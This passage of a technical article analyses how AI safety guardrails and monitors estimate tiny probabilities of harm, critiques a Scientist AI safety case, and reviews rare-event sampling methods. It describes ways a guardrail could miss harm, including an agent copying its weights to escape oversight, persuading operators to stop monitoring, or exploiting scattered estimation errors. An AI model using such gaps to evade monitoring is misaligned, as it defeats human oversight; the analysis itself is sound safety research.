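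Market prices are hard to check too. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) sorted 178 resolved contracts from the prediction market Polymarket into ten price ranges. The largest gap between price and outcome was in the 20% to 30% range, where 12% of the 33 contracts came true instead of the expected 25%. With so few contracts, chance alone typically produces an error of 7.5 percentage points, so a 13-point gap in the worst of ten ranges could easily be luck.

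### Classifiers and safety monitors

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that a 110-layer image classifier was much more confident than accurate, while a small network of a 1990s design was nearly calibrated. Later results were mixed, and Grefsrud and colleagues describe the evidence as conflicting. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites work showing that a network's structure matters more than its size, and that some newer designs are among the best calibrated.

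Most of this research measures only a model's confidence in its preferred answer. For a guardrail, the preferred answer is nearly always "safe", and it matters whether the remaining probability is 10^-6 or 10^-9. Lane warns that calibrating only the preferred answer may not be enough when an unlikely outcome would have severe consequences.

Researchers often deliberately exclude the smallest probabilities when they measure calibration. Kranzlein and colleagues studied two word-labelling networks, and more than 98% of the scores were below 0.0001. They excluded scores below a cut-off because so many near-zero scores, most with little error, would have hidden the errors on more likely labels. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the close decisions of a guardrail with a threshold of 10^-8 all fall in the range they excluded.

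Common cases can hide rare ones in an average calibration error. *EVEREST* (2026), which presents a model that forecasts solar flares, reports a calibration error of 0.0097 on 71,625 periods without a flare and 0.4236 on 104 periods with one. The average weighted by the number of periods is 0.0103. Grouping periods by outcome doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, because a user of the forecast doesn't yet know the outcome, but it does show how little the flares count in the overall average.

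Labeling errors are common in safety data, and they further limit how well a test can check the calibration of safety monitors, which score text or actions for danger. If one in a thousand safe items is mislabeled "harmful", then about one in a thousand of the items that a perfectly calibrated monitor scores at 10^-6 will be labeled harmful, and the monitor's estimates will look a thousand times too low.

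The table gives the lowest rate that each dataset could resolve. Limits from the 3/n rule assume that every forecast was for an unlikely event, the cases were independent and no event happened, so the real limits are higher.

| Source | Data | Lowest rate, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | Forecasts between the 10th and 90th percentiles | 10% |
| *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* | 87 conjectures | 3.4% |
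| *Winning by Peeking* | 178 contracts | 1.7% |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 297 questions | 1% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* | 300 questions | 1% |
| *EVEREST* | 71,729 periods | 0.004% |

Even the last figure is about 4,000 times larger than 10^-8.

### Rare text

Language models routinely assign extremely small probabilities to text, and anyone with access to those probabilities can read them directly, without waiting for rare events. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) compared sentences with common and rare words. In every base model, the probability of a sentence fell steadily as its words became rarer. The average log-probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest, which is a factor of about 13 if the logarithms are natural. The models therefore ranked the sentences sensibly, but this doesn't show that the probabilities are the right size, because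 the true frequency of each sentence is unknown. Earlier experiments found that older models underestimated the probability of rare sequences.

Models can also rank events in the wrong order. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models could not reliably give improbable events a higher probability than impossible ones. They did well when the possible event was also typical, or when its words were closely related to the context, which suggests that they partly relied on those cues. The tests were small, with 154 pairs of sentences per task in English and 57 in Mandarin. Still, the result matters for guardrails, which have to distinguish unusual accidents from impossible ones and can't rely on typicality to do so.

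Researchers can properly check estimates of small probabilities when the event is a model producing a particular output, because they can run a small model enough times to find the true value. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a family of scores designed to judge estimates of probabilities as small as 10^-5 to 10^-9. The same approach would not work for the probability of an accident, because nobody can repeat the real-world situation a billion times.

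### Why the usual measure misses the tail

A forecaster's target is, in the words of *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), an "unobservable ground-truth event probability". The only observation is whether the event happened. Researchers therefore group predictions into *bins*, often ten of equal width, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the fraction of events that happened. The most common summary is the *expected calibration error*:

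ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |f_b − q_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number, f_b is the fraction of events that happened and q_b is the average prediction.

Suppose a guardrail assigns every action a 10^-8 probability of causing harm, but one action in a thousand causes harm. Its estimates are too low by a factor of 100,000, yet its expected calibration error is only 0.001, which is 120 times smaller than Claude Opus 4.5's error on the prediction-market questions.

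Errors within a bin can also cancel. If half the actions get an estimate of 10^-6 and have a true risk of 0.002, while the other half get 0.002 and have a true risk of 10^-6, the average prediction and the average outcome match. With ten equal-width bins, all these actions fall into the first one, and the expected calibration error is zero even though the guardrail ranks the riskier half as safer.

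Narrower bins don't solve the problem without far more data. Kranzlein and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 200 predictions per bin. With five bins, checking one label separately would take at least 1,000 predictions of it, so a label that occurs 1% of the time would need a dataset of 100,000 words. But at a predicted probability of one in a million, 200 predictions would contain an average of 0.0002 events. A bin for estimates near 10^-8 would need about a billion actions to contain ten harm events.

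Average squared error, known in forecasting as the *Brier score*, is no better for this purpose. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that, on this score, no amount of skill with very rare events can make up for weakness in telling 40% chances from 60% chances. It also notes that a forecaster can look well calibrated on unlikely events by always giving the average rate. A guardrail that relied on such forecasts would be useless, as the earlier example of a constant 0.001 showed.

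### Calibrated overall, wrong in the tail

A model's forecasts can satisfy a test of overall calibration exactly and still be wrong about extremes. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* constructs an example, adapted here to the chemical plant. Suppose a model forecasts each day's peak pressure in a tank. Busy and quiet days are equally common, and the model correctly gives a 20% chance that the pressure will pass an alarm level on busy days and a 10% chance on quiet days.

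The forecast also includes percentiles. If it is calibrated, the pressure should exceed the 95th percentile on 5% of days. The table shows how often the pressure falls in each part of the forecast's upper range.

| | 80th–90th percentile | 90th–95th percentile | Above the 95th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy days | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| Quiet days | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| All days | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The bottom row matches what a perfectly calibrated forecast would produce, so a correction based on all days together would change nothing. But extreme pressures are almost twice as common as forecast on quiet days and only one-fifth as common as forecast on busy days. In the paper's simulations, a correction based on all cases left an average tail error of 6.5 percentage points, while one fitted only to cases beyond the alarm level reduced it to 3.6.

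### Repairing the probabilities

Recalibration methods adjust a network's outputs without changing the network. All of them need examples with known outcomes that the developer didn't use for training.

The simplest recalibration method is *temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues popularised. It divides the network's scores by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimise log loss on the extra examples. A temperature of 2 changes a small probability to roughly its square root, so 10^-8 becomes about 10^-4. *Platt scaling* also shifts all the scores by a constant. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016.

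These methods need few examples because they fit only one or two numbers, but they assume that a correction learned from common events also holds for rare ones. A temperature of 1.11 changes 10% to 12%, a difference that takes roughly 800 examples to detect. The same temperature changes 10^-8 to about 6 × 10^-8, and no ordinary dataset can show whether that is an improvement.

These methods also can't change the order of the estimates. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that Platt scaling made models nearly as well calibrated as one trained for the task, but no better at telling true hypotheses from false ones. In an unfamiliar field, the trained model stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. A guardrail moved from a chemical plant to a bank might estimate the average risk correctly but fail to identify which transactions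 are dangerous.

*Isotonic regression* is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises. It can therefore correct errors of different sizes in different ranges, provided that each range contains some harmful examples. But the fitted probability is zero for any score below that of the lowest-scoring harmful example. If that example scored 0.001, the guardrail will allow every action that the network scores below 0.001.

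The recalibration method in the paper on tail calibration applies to a measured quantity with a limit fixed in advance, such as the tank's pressure. It separately corrects the probability of passing the limit and the forecast of how far the quantity will go beyond it. On eight standard datasets, with the limit set so that about 10% of cases passed it, the method reduced the average tail error from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points.

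But the method needs enough cases beyond the limit. In the paper's simulations, when the forecasts were already correct and there were about five such cases, the full correction increased the tail error by 0.261, on a scale where zero is perfect. The simulations also included a partial correction, which applies only a fraction m/(m + 50) of the full one, where m is the number of tail cases. With five cases that fraction is about 9%, and the error rose by only 0.0075. When the original forecasts were badly wrong, the full correction helped even with five cases, and with about 200 it gave the largest improvement.

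A developer with five cases can't easily tell which situation applies. At a harm rate of 10^-8, collecting five cases would take about 500 million actions, and each case would be a catastrophe.

### Reliability that testing can't establish

Aviation engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that testing could not show that software met a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Similarly, a developer would need three centuries without a catastrophe to show from experience that its agents cause no more than one a century.

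They also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, and a system runs for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a year without a catastrophe, the chance of another year without one is one half, and the chance of another century without one is about 1%. A prior that strongly favours low failure rates can raise the 1% to 95% with the same record, but most of that confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including formal proofs, experience with similar systems and independently written versions of the same program. They concluded that none of it could justify that much more confidence, and that designers should avoid depending on software to be that reliable.

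Developers can test AI agents much faster than aircraft by running many copies in simulation. At a thousand simulated actions a second, 300 million actions take about three and a half days. But the resulting bound applies to the simulator, not necessarily to the real world. If the chemical plant's simulator is built on theory A, in which the setting has no connection with the safety valve, all 300 million simulated changes will be harmless, even if theory B is true and the real plant has a 10% chance of an accident.

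## Does the formal safety case for Scientist AI cover errors at small probabilities?

If testing can't show that a guardrail is reliable at 10^-8, a developer might rely instead on an argument about how the predictor learns. Bengio and colleagues make such an argument in their 2026 safety case for Scientist AI. Their argument is aimed at predictors that systematically underestimate harm, as one with hidden goals might. It offers much less protection against ordinary errors at small probabilities, many of which fall outside its stated scope.

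### Training without a stake in the outcome

A forecaster can be right by causing the outcome it predicted. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match, then plays for Brazil and throws the game. An AI whose forecasts influence events could also learn to make its predictions come true if training rewarded it for what happened after people used its answers.

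*Consequence-invariant training* removes that reward. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset, and nothing in the training objective, the updates or the choice between versions of the network may depend on the effects of using its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. Developers can also record them later and add them, as ordinary observations, to a larger dataset for a new training run.

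The formal definition of consequence invariance uses shuffles, which swap futures that are equally probable under the prior and leave the past unchanged. Training must treat a predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and a published forecast of "right" makes a step to the right more likely. A predictor could drive the number to 5 by forecasting "right" whenever it is lower and "left" whenever it is higher. Its mirror image would drive the number to −5, and consequence-invariant training doesn't favour either predictor. The symmetry doesn't exclude every kind of steering, because a predictor that drives the number to zero is its own mirror image.

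Scientist AI would avoid one source of error at small probabilities because it rules out post-training on human preferences, which can turn a 1% probability of "dangerous" into 10^-8. But accidents would still be scarce in the data, and the penalty for underestimating their probability would still be weak.

### Theorem 5.26

A predictor with no incentive to cause harm could still be dangerous by accident. To limit the probability of this, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into *loss bands*, groups with nearly the same training loss. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the comparison covers the whole deployment. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training,

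probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ E × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's parameters are random. E is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band (the paper calls these R_shell and C_bad, respectively). If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band before training, and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times as common, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

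The theorem requires a finite E that holds for every band and every training step. Training must also never produce a predictor that was impossible at the start. Under these conditions, the dangerous fraction is at most E × R in each band, and therefore overall. The hard part is showing that E and R are small. Neither can be calculated in practice, so the paper gives informal arguments for both.

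The argument for a small E is that training has no signal that favours dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only through accidental correlations. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many underestimates that fit together. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes the related claim that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

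The paper illustrates this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severely harming 100 users takes 100 wrongly approved replies to each of them, and that 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^-20,000.

Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

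### One underestimate or ten thousand

The same calculation gives 1% if a single underestimate is enough. If a thousand different actions could each cause a catastrophe, and the predictor has an independent 1% chance of underestimating the risk of each one, it has a 99.996% chance of underestimating at least one. Adding more possible errors to the list makes harm less likely if it requires all of them, but more likely if any one of them is enough.

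Bengio and colleagues therefore limit their argument to harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction, and they exclude harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" due to a lack of data or computing power. LawZero's announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also says that the case doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. The inequality in Theorem 5.26 still holds for such harms, since a predictor whose single error raises the risk enough counts as dangerous. But for these harms R may be 1% instead of 10^-20,000, and an E of 100 would make the bound useless.

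Many catastrophes would require a long series of harmful steps. An AI that gradually gained control of a company or persuaded its operators to stop monitoring it would need approval for many such steps, and the safety case is most convincing for harms like these. But a long plan may contain only one step that the guardrail should block, so one underestimate could be enough. For example, the paper lists copying the AI's weights to an external server as a way of escaping human oversight. If an agent already has legitimate access to the weights and the network, the guardrail could correctly approve everything up to the final transfer. LawZero's illustration of the guardrail concerns a single answer about whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. A single approved change at the chemical plant could also cause an accident.

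One innocent gap in what a network has learned can also cause many underestimates. A network that never learned theory B would underestimate the risk from every change that could disable the valve, at every plant with the same control software, which might add up to 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors never learned theory B, then 1% make all 10,000 errors. The safety case allows for this, because such a predictor can count as dangerous, but the argument that such predictors must be extraordinarily rare no longer works.

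When the predictor is guarding another AI, its errors also don't have to be coordinated to cause harm. That AI chooses which actions to propose, so scattered errors may be enough if it finds them.

### Small errors in the loss

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training penalises the errors a dangerous predictor would need to make. They don't specify a training loss, but under log loss, underestimating a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 1,000 raises the expected loss by only about 5.9 × 10^-6 nats. Underestimating a 50% risk by the same factor raises it roughly 500,000 times as much.

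The safety case requires training to give questions about harm at least a fixed share of the weight. If that share is 10%, and the network makes the one-in-a-million error on one in a thousand of these questions, its average loss rises by about 6 × 10^-10 nats. A loss band would have to be extremely narrow to tell this network apart from one without the errors.

According to an appendix to the paper, the argument that dangerous predictors are rare can fail if the harmful errors lie in "flat" directions, meaning changes to the predictor that hardly affect its loss. Underestimating tiny probabilities is a clear example of such a change, at least under log loss.

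According to the appendix, it also helps to start the network with log-odds near zero, so that it initially gives every event a probability of about 50%. An estimate of one in a million has log-odds of about −13.8, so dangerously low estimates are rare at first. But a guardrail with a threshold of 10^-6 is useful only if training lowers the estimates for nearly all safe actions below that threshold, and training may also lower the estimates for dangerous actions that resemble them.

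### What epistemic caution guarantees

A separate part of the safety case concerns accuracy. *Epistemic caution* means that the predictor is rarely confident when the exact posterior is not. For a chosen level ρ, the predictor Q fails on a question if

Q < ρ/2 while P_n > ρ,

or if it makes the corresponding error near 1. The predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of questions on which it fails approaches zero as training computation grows.

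With ρ at 0.01, an estimate of 10^-9 for a posterior risk of 0.009 doesn't count as a failure, because 0.009 is below 0.01. If the guardrail's threshold C is 10^-6, that estimate lets through an action whose posterior risk is 9,000 times the limit. For the definition of failure to be relevant at this threshold, ρ has to be about 2 × 10^-6. A failure then means the predictor's estimate is below C while the posterior risk is more than twice C, which is the mistake the guardrail needs to avoid.

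Bengio and colleagues prove epistemic caution from an assumption that the absolute error, |Q − P_n|, shrinks towards zero on all but a vanishing share of questions. Every failure involves an absolute error greater than ρ/2, so failures become rare once the error is usually smaller than that. For this threshold, the error must be below 10^-6. It would eventually get there with unlimited computation, but the proof doesn't establish how much computation that takes. A network with a typical error of 0.001 might look excellent but still have no useful guarantee.

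The error also has to be that small on the dangerous questions. Suppose one proposed action in ten million has a posterior risk of 50%, all the others are harmless, and the network outputs 10^-9 for everything. It fails on only 0.00001% of questions. At a million actions a day, the guardrail would on average allow a dangerous action every ten days, leading to a catastrophe every 20 days. Bengio and colleagues note that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions, and suggest extra conservatism in safety-critical uses.

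### A margin for error

Their way to be conservative is to leave a margin. If the predictor's error is at most δ, the guardrail can require

Q < C − δ,

which ensures that P_n is below C. With C at 0.1 and δ at 0.001, the guardrail blocks slightly more than before. With C at 10^-6 and the same δ, the right-hand side is negative, so the guardrail blocks everything. The margin becomes usable only when δ is below 10^-6.

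The bound on the error may also fail with some small probability, β. If β is one in a thousand and the failures include the dangerous actions, the average posterior risk per proposed action could be as high as C + β, or about 0.001. For a threshold of 10^-6, β has to be around 10^-6 too.

A margin based on ratios would suit small thresholds better. If developers knew that no estimate was more than ten times too low, they could keep the true probability of harm below a threshold C by allowing only actions with estimates below C/10. But the safety case does not bound the ratio of true to estimated probability after a finite amount of training. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future guardrails could estimate their own error and adjust the threshold, but if a network produced that error estimate, developers would also need evidence that it was accurate at small probabilities.

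### A guardrail that compares log-odds

The guardrail in the safety case blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by a chosen limit or more. With a limit of 1, it blocks any answer that would multiply the odds of harm by at least e (about 2.7).

This makes the guardrail very sensitive to small risks. If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 10^-12 to 10^-10, the log-odds rise by 4.6 and the guardrail blocks it. If releasing another answer raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.20, the log-odds rise by only 0.81 and the guardrail allows it, although it adds a billion times as much risk. From 10%, the guardrail would allow an increase to about 23%.

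That second result is unacceptable for a catastrophe. It could easily arise if developers define H broadly, for example as any major cyberattack this year, because such an event might be quite likely whatever the system does. Developers could avoid the problem by also limiting the increase in probability, or by defining H as harm to which the system's output contributes.

However, comparing log-odds removes some errors that a threshold on the probability itself would not. If the network underestimates both probabilities by the same factor, and both are small, the errors cancel. The constant shift in log-odds that comes from rebalanced training data also cancels.

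The error from a missing theory doesn't cancel, because it mainly affects the probability of harm if the action goes ahead. Suppose the chemical plant has a 0.0001 chance of an accident without the change. Under the exact posterior, the change adds 0.001 to that probability, which raises the log-odds by 2.4. A network that gives theory B too little weight adds only 0.00001, which raises them by about 0.1. With a limit of 1 on the rise, the network would allow a change that the exact posterior would block.

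Small rises can also add up. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.9 would all pass, but together they could raise its probability from one in a million to about 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest dividing a total limit among the releases. If a total limit of 1 is divided equally among a million releases, each may raise the log-odds by only 10^-6. The network would have to detect a change of one part in a million in the probability of harm.

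### What a floor hides

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the paper clips probabilities before converting them to log-odds. Anything below a floor, ε, counts as ε, and anything above 1 − ε counts as 1 − ε. The paper doesn't set a value for ε, so the table shows the effect of an illustrative floor of 10^-6.

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Rise in log-odds | Rise with the floor |
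|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-12 | 10^-10 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 10^-12 | 9 × 10^-7 | 13.7 | 0 |
| 10^-12 | 10^-5 | 16.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

In the second row, the risk rises 900,000-fold, but the guardrail registers no change. A million such releases a day would cause almost one catastrophe a day.

It isn't clear that the paper intends the floor to apply to the guardrail's calculation. Bengio and colleagues introduce clipping for "probabilities entering logit expressions", which would include that calculation. But they introduce it after defining the guardrail, alongside the limit on risk for the whole deployment, and refer back to it only when calculating that total risk. The guardrail could work without clipping, since the predictor never outputs exactly 0 or 1. A floor of 10^-6 may be reasonable for the total risk, because it ignores a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe over the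 entire deployment, but it could be disastrous if applied to each release separately.

A suitable floor could also make the guardrail more practical. Without one, an answer that raises the risk from 10^-30 to 10^-20 would count as extremely dangerous. Whenever the risk of withholding the answer is below the floor, a log-odds limit of 1 works like an ordinary probability threshold at about 2.7 times the floor. A developer who wants this threshold, C, to be 10^-8 could therefore set the floor at about 3.7 × 10^-9.

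The paper represents each prediction as a binary fraction with a fixed number of bits, which also limits how small a positive prediction can be. With 16 bits, the smallest positive probability is about 1.5 × 10^-5. A positive probability below 10^-8 requires at least 27 bits.

### Safe according to the posterior

The safety case uses the exact posterior, P_n, to measure danger, rather than the real-world probability, P*. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep total risk within the limit, and this risk is also measured by P_n. If theory B is true at the plant and the guardrail allows the change, the real risk is 10%, but only the posterior's 0.001 counts towards the total.

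Several other problems are outside the paper's scope, including deliberate misuse, questions designed to fool the predictor, interactions between several predictors, and a prior or dataset engineered to cause harm. The paper also doesn't establish the safety of agents built around the predictor. Its formal guardrail blocks or releases the predictor's own answers, so a developer who uses the guardrail to check another AI's actions needs a further argument that the combined system is safe.

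### Responses and tests

The safety case contains no experiments, and most of the discussion around it concerns the design as a whole. *AI Safety (2026)*, a September paper, describes the Scientist AI as one of several overlapping safeguards, complementing independent verification and operational controls. This overlap is a sensible way to handle isolated mistakes, since a separate safety system at the plant could stop an accident that the guardrail failed to predict.

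*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the earlier harm bounds, asks whether developers can enforce a guarantee's conditions without assuming what the guarantee is meant to establish. The same question applies to Theorem 5.26. To show that E is small, a developer has to show that training doesn't favour dangerous predictors, which is a large part of what the safety case is meant to prove.

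To check whether R is small, Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks, comparing those with similar losses, and searching for dangerous ones. They also propose testing whether information available during training, such as the size of the updates, helps to identify the dangerous networks. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that R is small, but a search that found none would be only weak evidence for it. If 300 networks sampled at random from a loss band included no dangerous ones, the 3/n rule would imply only that the dangerous fraction in that band is below about 1%, even if researchers could recognise every dangerous network.

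Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Researchers could test estimates of very small probabilities sooner in a small artificial world like the exploding bandit, where they can calculate the exact posterior, P_n. They could train a network on that world and measure the ratio of its estimate, Q, to P_n for harms with posterior probabilities of 10^-6 or 10^-8. This would show how much training the network needs to estimate such small probabilities accurately.

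## Can sampling methods measure probabilities too small to observe?

Developers may want to know how often a model does something dangerous, such as recommending that plant operators disable a safety device. *Low-probability estimation* means estimating this rate when the behaviour is too rare to appear in ordinary samples. The rate is easier to measure than the frequency of accidents because developers can change what they sample and then correct for the change.

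### Making the event common

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from a *proposal*, a second distribution in which the behaviour is common. Let f(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, let g(x) be its probability under the proposal, and let I(x) be 1 if x shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Summing over all possible outputs, the rate of the behaviour is

sum of f(x) × I(x) = sum of g(x) × [f(x) / g(x)] × I(x).

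Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves the total unchanged but turns the right-hand side into an average over outputs from the proposal. A developer can therefore sample from the proposal, score each output f(x)/g(x) if it shows the behaviour and zero otherwise, and average the scores. This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions, provided the proposal can produce every relevant output that the original model can.

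Suppose the true rate is 10^-6, and the proposal produces the behaviour 10% of the time, with the same weight for every such output. The weight is then 10^-6 / 0.1 = 10^-5. In 1,000 samples the behaviour appears about 100 times, give or take 9.5, so the estimate is

100 × 10^-5 / 1,000 = 10^-6,

with a relative error of about 10%. Plain sampling also needs about 100 occurrences for that accuracy, which takes 100 million samples.

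Computing the weights requires both f(x) and g(x). Anyone with access to a language model's token probabilities can calculate both for its text, but nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for accidents at a real chemical plant.

In practice the weights are rarely equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. In relative terms, the variance of an estimate from N samples is

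(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the share of proposal outputs that show the behaviour. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the proposal distorts the mix of those outputs. It is zero if the proposal makes all of them more common by the same factor. With r at 0.1, D at 0 and 1,000 samples, the variance is 0.009, and its square root is the 9.5% in the example.

Keeping D small is hard for long texts because a text's weight is the product of one ratio per token. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 tokens gives a weight of about 117.

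### When the proposal misses a route

Suppose the model at the plant recommends disabling a safety device in one answer in a million. Of these recommendations, 1% appear in a plain sentence and 99% inside a block of control code. The developer's proposal produces the plain sentence in 10% of its answers, but the dangerous code in only one in ten million.

A run of 1,000 samples will contain about 100 plain sentences, each with a weight of 10^-7, and almost certainly no dangerous code. The estimate will be about 10^-8, with an apparent error of about 10%, but the true rate is a hundred times higher.

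The method is still unbiased, since its estimate averages exactly 10^-6 over all runs. About one run in 10,000 will include the dangerous code, whose weight of 9.9 raises that run's estimate to about 0.01. But a developer who does one run will almost always get an estimate of 10^-8. They would need about ten million samples to expect a single example of the dangerous code, compared with about one million under plain sampling.

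In this example D is about 980,000 and the true relative error is about 9,900%. The developer can't discover this from the samples, because they don't contain the missing route. Yang and colleagues use the spread of the observed weights to monitor their proposals, but acknowledge that this spread can't show whether a proposal covers routes nobody has seen.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare event through a series of less extreme ones. Suppose a score measures how close an output is to the behaviour, and a score of 60 or more counts as the behaviour itself. Then

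P(score ≥ 60) = P(score ≥ 10) × P(score ≥ 20, given ≥ 10) × … × P(score ≥ 60, given ≥ 50).

If each of the six factors is 0.1, the product is 10^-6. The developer starts with 1,000 outputs and keeps the 100 or so that score at least 10. The developer then copies these and randomly varies the copies to produce a new set of 1,000 outputs that all score at least 10, keeps those that reach 20, and so on.

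If the samples at each level were independent, the final estimate would have a relative error of about 23% after 6,000 samples. Plain sampling would need about 18 million samples for the same accuracy. Reaching 10^-8 takes two more levels, whereas plain sampling would need a hundred times as many samples. In practice, copies of the same output resemble each other, so the error is larger than calculated here.

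The probabilities multiply as they would for an accident that requires a valve, an alarm and an operator to fail, except that they now belong to stages of a single event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes an adaptive version in which the algorithm sets each level from the scores it has just observed, so the developer doesn't have to choose the levels beforehand.

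Splitting can also miss a route. If an answer looks harmless until its last line of code, its score will be low for most of its length, and the early levels will probably discard it. The ideal score for an unfinished answer would be the probability that it ends in the behaviour. But Yang and colleagues point out that for an empty answer, this probability is the rate the developer is trying to estimate. The developer can't calculate it by checking every continuation either, because even GPT-2 Small, an early language model with about 120 million parameters, has about 10^47 possible outputs of ten tokens.

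### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested several methods on events whose rates they could measure by brute force. They used three small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. They drew prompts at random from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, and jumbled English or Spanish words. The rare event was the model giving a particular token its highest score for the next position.

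To find the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) prompts from each distribution. They usually chose 256 target tokens with rates between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method had a budget of about 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With that budget, plain sampling has a 52% chance of never producing a token with a rate of 10^-5, and a 99.99% chance of never producing one with a rate of 10^-9.

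Even the brute-force estimates are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a rate of 10^-9 appears about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured rate has a relative error of nearly 50%.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the *Itakura–Saito loss*:

(true rate / estimate) − ln(true rate / estimate) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so a tenfold error gives the same loss at 10^-9 as at 10^-5. The loss is zero for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. It penalizes a thousandfold underestimate about 170 times as much as a thousandfold overestimate, whereas log loss on a rare event penalizes the overestimate more.

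Both of the benchmark's importance samplers look for prompts that raise the target token's score. The simpler one treats each position in the prompt separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at that position would raise the score, samples the helpful tokens more often, and repeats the process with the new prompts.

The other sampler takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that favours high target scores. It can therefore find tokens that raise the score only when they appear together, such as two matching words at the end of a prompt.

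The table gives the average loss (lower is better) over the eight distributions. It includes two methods that extrapolate from the network's internal values and the best single guess for all tokens, which represents plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
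| Activation extrapolation, recombined components | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Activation extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Both importance samplers beat both activation methods on average. The sampler that treats positions separately worked best on the smallest model, and the random-walk sampler worked best on the larger two. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

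The best methods were still inaccurate. An estimator that was always eleven times too high, or nearly four times too low, would score about 1.48. Wu and Hilton also measured squared error on a logarithmic scale, which put the random walk's typical error on the four-layer model at a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for the constant guess.

These scores also benefit from a correction that a developer couldn't make in practice. The loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, which happens whenever a sampler finds no prompt that triggers the token. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* argues that those true rates would be unavailable in deployment. It proposes a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates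 than overestimates. That choice can change which method scores best, because a method that tends to overestimate does better when underestimates are penalised more heavily.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the benchmark is far from realistic. Real prompts aren't strings of independent tokens, and a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. An agent's dangerous behaviours usually involve long outputs or many actions.

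### Rare harmful answers

Angell and colleagues studied longer outputs by estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request. They first had five models each answer 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The automated judge's mistakes, discussed earlier, also affect these figures.

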